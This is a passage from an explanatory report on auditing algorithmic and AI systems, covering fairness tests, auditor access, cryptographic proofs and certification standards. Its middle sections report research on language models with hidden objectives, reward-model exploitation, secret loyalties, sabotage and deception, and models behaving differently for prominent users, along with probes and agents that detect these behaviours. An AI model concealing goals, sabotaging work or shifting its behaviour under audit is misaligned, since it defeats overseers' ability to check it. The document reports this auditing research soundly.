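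4. Stop when the highest and lowest gaps are close enough, and report the midpoint.

Estimating the gap to within ε by random sampling takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many queries. For simple linear models and well-behaved data, choosing the queries well can make the number proportional to d × log(1/ε) instead, where d is the number of facts about each applicant. Yan and Zhang proved that one version of their procedure is the best possible among those that don't use randomness, but that version would take far too long to compute, so they also designed a practical one.

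Their procedure also protects against a company switching, after an audit, to a less fair model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. In Yan and Zhang's constructed example, the auditor samples half of the people in one group at random, and the company can then change the parity gap by up to 50 points by changing its decisions about the other half. Their procedure prevents this because it stops only when every model that fits the answers has nearly the same gap. The guarantee fails if the new model is a kind the auditor did not consider.

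That is a serious limitation for language models, because no auditor can list all the models that might fit the answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) adapts the approach to black-box models that score text, for example by how toxic a comment is. It uses stand-in models to set upper and lower bounds on the gap, then queries the comments on which the stand-ins at the two bounds disagree most. The stand-ins help choose the queries and do not have to imitate the language model closely.

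The code that Yan and Zhang supplied handles only two groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends active auditing to more than two, and tests it on German credit data with four groups defined by sex and marital status. The paper also counts how many individual predictions the audit exposes, because someone with enough of them could copy the company's model. Auditors still need data even when they choose their queries well. Goyal, Cen and Ho found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that data and computing power matter more than access to the model's internals for estimating a parity gap.

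### Checking a system that keeps running

A one-off audit cannot detect a problem that appears later, so an auditor may want to check a system every month. Standard tests assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. If the auditor instead tests again after each new batch of data and stops at the first significant result, each test is another chance for a false alarm. In experiments reported in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023), this practice sometimes raised the false alarm rate above 50%.

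Their alternative imagines a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. She starts with $1. Each round, she sees one decision about a man and one about a woman, and her money changes according to this rule:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (decision for the man − decision for the woman))

A selection counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The stake, λ, can be positive or negative, and she sets it using only the results of earlier rounds. With a stake of 0.2, she gains 20% when the program selects the man and rejects the woman, loses 20% when it does the reverse, and otherwise breaks even.

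If the program selects men and women at the same rate, her bets gain nothing on average, whatever stakes she chooses. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits her chance of ever reaching $20 to 5%. So if she reaches $20, the auditor can reject the claim that the program is fair, with a false alarm rate of at most 5% however often anyone has looked at the results.

At selection rates of 50% and 38%, a sceptic who knew the best stake from the start would need about 200 rounds on average to detect the gap. A real auditor would need more, because they have to learn the stake from the data. Halving the gap makes the audit a little over four times as long.

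Chugg and colleagues tested the method on credit, census and health insurance data. It usually detected unfairness sooner than conventional tests corrected for repeated looks at the data. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting method kept false alarms within the limit, but the corrected tests sometimes exceeded it. A bettor can also choose a size below which a gap does not count as a violation. But if an unfair period is short, she may never win enough to detect it.

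### When the target is wrong

None of these methods helps if a system is predicting the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*). But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

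The usual measures would not have revealed this. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm was well calibrated for cost. Black patients were about 12% of the people in the study and 17.7% of those selected, so the algorithm would have appeared to favour them if judged by an impact ratio. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with records of patients' illnesses. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected to 46.5%.

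This was still a comparison between groups, but it required a measure of need that the algorithm's designers had not used. No such independent measure exists for COMPAS, because nobody has a full record of crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

Some faults would not show up in any comparison of outcomes between groups. A hiring program that picked applicants at random would be useless, but its impact ratio would be close to 1 and its error rates would be equal across groups. Biases within a program can also cancel out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a model might favour a group based on one fact and penalise it based on another, so that the two biases offset each other in the totals but still harm individuals.

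To detect this, Ferrara proposes a second model that predicts a person's group using only how much each fact contributed to the decision about them. If its predictions are better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. The difference in treatment may still be justified, because the groups may differ in experience or other relevant qualifications. Ferrara also offers a test of whether a ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for such factors, but someone has to decide which factors are legitimate.

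Ragnedda and Ruiu call it "bias laundering" when an institution turns a political choice into a technical target and an audit then approves the result. They want auditors to establish who chose the objective, what alternatives were considered, who benefits, who is harmed by errors and who can challenge a decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised this kind of objection to the city's welfare model. To assess it, an auditor would need to read the contracts and planning documents and interview the officials who approved the project.

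## How much must an auditor see, and can the evidence be trusted?

Most companies won't give an outsider contracts, planning documents and interviews with officials. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues reviewed the outside audits that developers of leading AI models had agreed to. In nearly all of them, the auditors relied on sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. Some developers have since let evaluators work inside the company. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs, and the answer depends largely on what the auditor is trying to find out.

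### What each kind of access can show

Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things that a company could open to an auditor.

| Access to | What an auditor might learn about a hiring program | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some groups hardly appear in it | How the program behaves, because the same data can produce very different models |
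| Training procedure | What the developers told the program to aim for | How well it meets that aim, and what else it learned |
| The model's structure, without the numbers it learned | Which facts it uses, and how its parts connect | How it treats any particular applicant |
| The trained model | How it responds to any application the auditor submits | Why the developers built it that way |

An auditor can learn a lot from the training procedure. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed began giving emotional reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when it ranked posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company to justify it years earlier.

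But the first three do not show how the finished system behaves, so Cen and Alur insist on black-box access as a minimum. The same black-box test works on any hiring program, whatever technology it uses, and still works after the developer changes the model. Black-box access also exposes less of the company's property than the alternatives. Cen and Alur accept that this access cannot reveal the developers' intentions, which US law often considers when deciding who is to blame.

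Casper and colleagues think this minimum is too low for a rigorous audit. A black-box auditor has to guess which inputs to try, and can miss rare failures because a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could test. The auditor also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. Asking the chatbot isn't a reliable way to find out, because language models often explain their own decisions inaccurately.

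White-box access lets an auditor calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the system fail, instead of searching by trial and error. It can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. To find out whether a chatbot panders to users' politics, a black-box auditor can only try many conversations and report finding no pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's activations differ between conservative and liberal users. If they don't, the model has no basis for treating the two groups differently. Casper and colleagues admit that methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

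"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also argues that auditors should see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors who know what the company has already tested can look for other problems. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found child-abuse material that the datasets' creators had overlooked.

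The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues accept that it is useful. They differ mainly over what access auditors should expect by default. Cen and Alur want audits that can cover many systems at a reasonable cost, and no standard procedure can adapt to the internals of every system. This argument is strong when a regulator has hundreds of hiring programs to check, but weaker for a single model with millions of users, where a tailor-made investigation is worth the expense.

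### Trade secrets, privacy and theft

Companies object to wider access because it could reveal trade secrets or personal data, or help someone steal the model. Legislators have often accepted these objections. Under California's privacy law, the rules on risk assessments do not require a business to disclose trade secrets, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to keep what they learn confidential. When lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

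Theft is a real risk, since anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. But limiting auditors to black-box access does not eliminate that risk. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which people used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train an imitation.

Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection:

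- **Technical.** The auditor runs white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model, and the company then runs them on the real one.
- **Physical.** The auditor works in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
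- **Legal.** Contracts and professional rules punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

No one has yet designed an interface that is flexible enough for every test and also fully secure, because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. But AI companies already trust their own employees with these secrets, even though the companies regularly hire from each other. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors.

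Focusing on technical access may also be a mistake. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that auditors primarily need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

### Can data make up for limited access?

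In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment that measured the value of access alongside two other resources, data and computing power. They did not use human auditors. Instead they trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform an auditor's task, and gave each probe a different combination of the three resources:

- **Access** began with the model's final output. The next level added the raw scores or probabilities behind the output, and further levels added the activations of the model's inner layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.
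- **Data** meant the number of queries or conversations available to the probe.
- **Computing power** meant the size of the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If a probe with less access and more data performs as well as one with more access and less data, an auditor could trade access for data.

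| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the demographic parity gap? | Is this the model's real answer to the query, or its answer to a different one? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
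| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Most useful resource | Data and computing power | Access | Access, up to the first inner layer |

**Fairness.** A larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated parity gap by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the parity gap depends only on the model's outputs.

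**Manipulated answers.** Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on how well they separated manipulated answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 however much data and computing power they had. Access to the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, access to the inner layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input by another 0.05, to about 0.69. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

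The lie-detection probes were trained on conversations in which researchers had instructed a language model either to tell the truth or to deceive. More training data could nearly make up for a lack of access to the model's inner layers. On average, probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no inner layers, and 0.92 with 100 conversations and one inner layer. With 3,000 conversations and one inner layer, they scored 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing, except on the model Mistral.

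The high scores for detecting lies did not carry over to other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but only 0.67 on others, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something. For one kind of lie, they did no better than guessing on two of the models. More data often made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lie, probably because they were learning details of the training examples instead of general signs of lying.

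So the experiment supports Cen and Alur on fairness and Casper and colleagues on manipulation. An auditor measuring a hiring program's parity gap would do better to negotiate for more queries than for the program's weights.

The exact numbers are less useful to a real auditor. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers in advance. For the fairness task, they trained the probes on 1,155 models whose gaps they had already measured, but a real auditor usually has one system and does not know its gap. The experiment also did not test access to weights, training data or documents, or the ability to retrain a model, all of which Casper and colleagues consider important. A cleverer method might also achieve more than these probes with the same resources.

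### A game with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how access affects human auditors. It organised an auditing game, in which one group builds a model with a known fault and others try to find the fault. Four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Many chatbots learn during training from a second model that scores their answers, and this chatbot had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring and to conceal that it was doing so. The visible signs were odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

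Goyal and colleagues recount that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This supports giving auditors wider access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more. With only a few teams compared, the difference could also reflect their skill.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its activations found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both the training-data search and the activation tools were key to finding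 the objective. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so the agent may do less well on an unfamiliar model.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recreated the model using Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Simple black-box methods failed to reveal its objective. Two of these methods had produced relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts in the original game, but both rates were close to zero in the replication.

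Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers found a pattern of activation that appeared when the model exploited the scoring, for example by recommending films for no reason or writing whole numbers with decimals. The pattern also appeared in text about chemistry and technology, so an auditor might not have understood it. The researchers did not run a new game, so they could not say whether the discovery would have led a team to the objective.

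### AI systems as auditors

A single game is weak evidence about hidden faults in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. None readily admitted its behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

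With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many different openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining or altering activations helped with some of the models that were easier to audit, but one intended to make models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

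These results seem to contradict the auditing game, where access to the internals helped. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Most of the AuditBench behaviours show up in what a model writes, so an auditor who tries enough situations can see them. In the game, the odd habits were visible but the objective behind them was not. The best black-box tools in AuditBench also require more than an ordinary chat service offers, so an outsider with a customer account could not use all of them.

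The agent also had trouble using good evidence. Some tools produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them separately, but did not help the agent. The agent used these tools too little, could not tell their clues from noise, or failed to turn the clues into a correct guess.

Companies already use such agents on real models. Anthropic's *Petri*, a free tool, turns short written instructions into long simulated conversations with the model it is testing. Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 instructions and observed behaviour such as deception and cooperation with human misuse.

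Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how much such an audit depends on human judgement. They gave a human auditor five models to classify, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor read reports and conversations produced by Petri and classified all five correctly within two hours. Petri's summaries and average scores would have clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs on their own. Petri had also recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but these did not show in the averages over roughly 2,100 conversations. The auditor found these conversations by reading the ones with the highest scores.

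That was an easy test, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Automated audits can also make a model look safer than it is. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing AI auditors often refuse to act as a malicious user, or fail to obtain harmful results when they do, and so underestimate the risk of catastrophic misuse.

### Does it matter who is asking?

A system can behave differently under audit than in ordinary use, even if nobody intended it to. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the results apply to the system the public encounters.

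One potential cause is that a model may recognise the person using it. Some AI tools give the model the user's email address. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study by the non-profit lab Transluce of whether the user's identity changes a model's answers. The researchers kept the questions the same and changed only the apparent user, choosing from 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known AI figures, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

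Claude was less confident when the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure than when the user appeared to be an ordinary person. Its confidence that it would act as it had just said it would was 1.4 percentage points lower, and its confidence that it could solve a hard problem was 1.5 points lower. It also graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average differences are small, but some individuals had a larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

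Zhong and colleagues repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity. Confidence fell in 22 models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. Some older models mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, in up to 64% of cases. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never did, although their answers still changed, so reading a model's reasoning would not reliably reveal the effect.

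The study gives auditors a reason to vary the identities they use and to run some tests from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts. Many safety tests use invented people and companies, which could miss behaviour that depends on a real person's identity. The study does not show that any model was trying to deceive an auditor, and the changes in behaviour were not obviously harmful.

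### Comparing the official evidence with the live system

An auditor can collect the same kind of evidence twice, once through the company and once independently. For Meta's ad delivery, Guidehouse relied on the company's totals, while Imana and colleagues used their own test ads. If the two sources differ by more than chance would produce, the auditor has grounds to demand an explanation.

The comparison works only if the auditor knows how closely the sources should agree. Data from volunteers may differ from a company's records because the volunteers are unusual, or because the company updated its system between the two collections. A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove misconduct.

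Unannounced sampling avoids some of these problems. Suppose a regulator holds a copy of the credit model that an auditor examined at Ana's bank. It could arrive without warning, pick past decisions at random from the bank's records, and run the same applications through its copy. If a share f of the bank's decisions do not match the audited model, the chance of finding at least one mismatch among k decisions is:

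1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of decisions do not match, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% do not match, the regulator needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The regulator must choose the cases itself, from records that include every decision. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the regulator would have to compare patterns across many answers.

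Chiodo also favours sampling real use, and says "testing environments cannot be trusted alone". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that human review of random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points are reasonable and support using both methods. Auditors can use tests before release to explore situations that have not yet arisen, and sampling to check whether the results still hold afterwards.

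### Fixing the evidence in advance

The regulator's copy is useful only if everyone agrees that it is the model the auditor examined. A cryptographic commitment can establish which model that was, even if the bank does not want to hand over a copy. It works like a sealed envelope, in that the bank fixes the contents now and can prove later what they were.

1. The bank combines the model file with a secret random number and puts them through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint.
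2. It publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the model from it, and the random number prevents anyone from testing guesses.
3. The auditor examines the model on the bank's premises, recalculates the fingerprint and confirms that it matches.
4. Months later, an inspector recalculates the fingerprint of the model on the bank's servers. If the bank has changed even one number in the file, the result will be different.

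The bank cannot produce a second model with the same fingerprint, because finding one would take an impossible amount of computation. But any legitimate update changes the fingerprint, so the bank has to register each new version and someone has to decide whether it needs another audit. The method also shows only which file is on the server, not whether that file produced Ana's score.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to close that gap. An organisation would commit to its decision rule in advance and then prove, without revealing the rule, that it had applied it to each decision.

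### Proving a decision without revealing the model

Such a proof is called a zero-knowledge proof. It convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In Ana's case, the statement might be: "The model we registered in March, applied to your data, gives a score of 0.38." There are several ways to construct the proof, and many of them follow roughly these steps:

1. The bank publishes commitments to its model and to Ana's data. It opens the second one for Ana, so that she can check her own details.
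2. It writes out the model's calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications.
3. It runs the calculation on Ana's data and records the result of every step.
4. It encodes these results as polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and commits to them. The encoding ensures that a certain equation between the polynomials holds for every value of x only if every step is correct.
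5. The person checking the proof picks a random value of x. The bank reveals what its polynomials equal at that value and proves that the answers match its commitments.
6. The checker tests the equation at that one value.

One test is enough because two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. If the highest power of x is d, they agree at no more than d values. Suppose d is one million and the checker picks from about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If the bank has falsified even one step, the chance that the equation still holds is at most:

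10⁶ ÷ 10⁷⁷ = 10⁻⁷¹

The bank mixes random numbers into the polynomials before committing to them, so the revealed values carry no information about the model. Software usually derives x from the commitments with a hash function, so the bank cannot choose a convenient value, and anyone can check the proof later without contacting the bank.

Checking a proof is quick, but producing one takes far more computation than running the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that they could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, one machine could produce 96 proofs a day, which is far too few for a popular chatbot. A bank's credit model may be millions of times smaller, so its proofs would take much less computation. A company with a large model could commit to all its outputs and then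 prove only those an inspector picks at random.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training. A company commits to its data and its model's weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. It can then answer an auditor's question, such as whether the data include a particular copyrighted work, and prove that the answer is correct. The company must still reveal the model's structure. The researchers demonstrated the method on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are much smaller than leading language models.

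A valid proof would show Ana that the bank had applied its registered model to the data it committed to, but not that the data were true. If the bank had recorded her income incorrectly and she did not notice, the proof would still be valid even though the score was wrong. The proof also would not show that the bank had based its decision on the score, since a clerk could have overruled it.

The proof would not show that the model was fair, either. A bank could use the same technique to prove its model's impact ratio, but the result would apply only to the applicants it included. If the bank left out people it had rejected, the ratio would be misleading even though the proof was valid. An auditor would need a complete list of applicants from a source the bank does not control.

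## Which standards do auditors work to?

Evidence is useful to an auditor only if there is something to compare it with. Laws and ethical principles are often too vague for this, so auditors also use standards, which are agreed documents that set requirements or give guidance. Standards for AI cover three different things:

- **An organisation's processes.** A management-system standard might require the vendor of a hiring program to assess how the program affects applicants and keep a record.
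- **A product's performance.** A performance standard might require the program's impact ratio to be at least 0.8.
- **The auditor's own conduct.** A standard for auditors might cover their training, their independence and the time they spend on each audit.

A certificate for a company's processes is weak evidence about its products, because the company chooses its own targets. A vendor could measure an impact ratio of 0.6 every month, have a manager accept the risk each time, and still follow its procedures.

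### The main standards

| Standard | What an auditor checks | Who issues the result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing its AI | A certification body | Published in December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nothing directly, because it is guidance on impact assessments | Nobody | Published in May 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether a certification body is fit to audit against 42001 | An accreditation body | Published in July 2025 |
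| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing directly, because it is voluntary guidance | Nobody | Version 1.0 published in January 2023 |
| AIUC-1 | How an AI agent behaves, and the vendor's controls over it | The company that wrote the standard | Launched in 2025 |

A company seeking certification to ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body, and an accreditation body checks that certifier. ISO and IEC, which publish the standard, do not issue certificates. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. The standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out ten months later, so the earliest certifiers started work before it was final.

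ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on impact assessments. It covers where an organisation will use a system and in which languages, whom the system affects, how it might fail and how people might misuse it. An auditor can use it to judge whether a company's assessment left something out, but companies can't be certified against it.

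NIST, the US standards agency, groups the advice in its framework under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It has also published a table matching the framework's recommendations to the clauses of a late draft of 42001, so a company can use much of the same evidence for both. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

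### One requirement, from clause to finding

Suppose the vendor of the credit model that scored Ana, the refused bank customer, wants a 42001 certificate. Clause 6.1.4 requires the vendor to have a process for assessing how its systems affect people. According to *AI system impact assessment*, a guide from the compliance software company Cyberday, the assessment covers individuals, communities and society, and includes foreseeable abuse as well as planned uses. Clause 8.4 requires the vendor to carry out the assessments and repeat them when it makes significant changes.

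1. The auditor reads the vendor's written procedure, and checks that it covers harm to people like Ana as well as risks to the vendor's business.
2. The auditor asks for the completed assessment of the credit model, which is dated March. Konfirmity's *ISO 42001 Requirements* notes that documents like this are the first evidence an auditor requests.
3. The auditor compares it with the vendor's release records. In June, the vendor began using data on applicants' rent payments, which the assessment doesn't mention.
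4. A product manager confirms in an interview that nobody repeated the assessment.
5. The auditor records a "nonconformity", citing clause 8.4, the two documents and the interview.
6. Under clause 10.2, the vendor has to correct the problem and deal with its cause, for example by blocking any release that lacks an updated assessment.

A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on the whole management system, and the certifier then withholds the certificate until the vendor fixes the problem. For a minor one, the vendor needs only an acceptable plan to fix it. A single missed update would probably be minor.

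None of these steps shows whether the rent data made the model less fair to Ana. The vendor could resolve the finding by writing a new assessment in which it predicts more wrongful refusals and explains why it accepts them.

### A certificate that includes tests

AIUC-1 comes closer to a performance standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, designed it for AI agents, such as a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. As Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security and reliability. They cover risks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read.

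AIUC and an audit firm divide the work. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor, says that AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. The audit firm collects evidence about the vendor's controls and writes the report. AIUC then issues the certificate.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. This is useful because a vendor may replace the model an agent runs on several times a year. But Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a customer has to ask for the latest retest results. The vendor also decides which agent and tools the audit covers, and can satisfy some of the controls on safety and social harm with documents alone.

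In October 2026 the AICPA, the US accountants' institute, announced a joint offering with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as data security. A customer would receive evidence about both the vendor's processes and the agent's behaviour. The AICPA is also taking comments on a proposed revision of the SOC 2 criteria until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

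The head of Schellman, which sells independent assessments, calls the joint offering promising but says better methods cannot guarantee credible results without competent, independent assessors (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Independence is a particular concern with AIUC-1, because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money if a certified agent causes harm.

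### Conformity assessment in the European Union

These certificates are voluntary. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, usually the company that developed it, to show that the system meets legal requirements before selling it or putting it into use. This process is called a conformity assessment. Whether the provider can do the assessment itself depends on the type of system.

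| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and most other stand-alone uses | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | August 2, 2028 |

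In a self-assessment, the provider checks its quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Ana's vendor could do all this without any outsider examining the credit model, although a regulator could investigate later.

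National authorities designate the outside assessors, called notified bodies. These bodies examine the quality-management system and the technical documentation, and can obtain access to training data. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that manufacturers who follow harmonised standards can still assess their own products if the law on those products allows it. A product therefore does not automatically need a notified body just because it contains high-risk AI.

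European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, regulators presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Regulators can rebut the presumption with evidence, but the provider doesn't have to work out from the Act's general wording what counts as, say, an appropriate level of accuracy. A 42001 certificate does not create this presumption.

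The standards, which a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing, are late. No draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when the committee released one on quality management. The European Union cited the delay, along with slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, as a reason for amending the AI Act. The EU also called for further standards that combine the Act's requirements with those of existing product laws.

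The Digital Omnibus on AI amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules had been due to apply six days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates, which give providers of stand-alone systems another 16 months. The amendments also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality-management system, which only the smallest could use before.

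Notified bodies that already assess regulated products may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them for 18 months, until January 2028. The rules for those products apply only after that date, so these bodies will presumably need a separate designation under the AI Act to continue.

### DNA software that met the standard

Forensic laboratories in the United States already work to a standard for testing software, and their results show how little compliance can mean. The software, known as probabilistic genotyping software, helps analysts interpret DNA from a crime scene, often a mixture from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

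likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability if the suspect did not

A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample as if it is not. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, had produced results for more than 690,000 cases worldwide by March 2025, according to its developers.

A laboratory has to test such a program before using it. ASB 018, a standard published by a forensic science standards board in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. In one federal case, the judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results. In two others, judges excluded results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had tested.

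Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined whether compliance deserves that trust. They found five public test reports in a national repository, all on STRmix and totaling more than 280 pages. They listed every "shall" requirement for laboratories in ASB 018 and interpreted ambiguous wording in the laboratory's favor. On that reading, all five reports complied. They then compared the reports with the standard's apparent goals, stated in its text and an accompanying factsheet.

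The reports fell short at every stage, from deciding what to test to publishing the results. The software needs an analyst to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. Two laboratories used the true number instead, which nobody knows in a real case. In 2021, New York City's laboratory used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. As a result, the software missed some real contributors.

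The laboratories also rarely defined an acceptable result in advance. Maryland's state police found that the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of people who had not contributed to a sample and missed up to 16% of those who had. They concluded that it had performed "as expected". An earlier New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". No report used the errors to rule out any type of sample, though a central purpose of the tests was to set such limits.

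No laboratory explained why it had tested enough samples. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York tested 40. Even if a laboratory found no errors in 17 mixtures, the true error rate could be as high as 16%, because the chance of finding no errors at that rate is (1 − 0.16)¹⁷, or about 5%. With 40 mixtures, the limit would be about 7%.

Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the standard's wording. They recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum work required and which steps must come first. Following this advice could change ASB 018 in the following ways.

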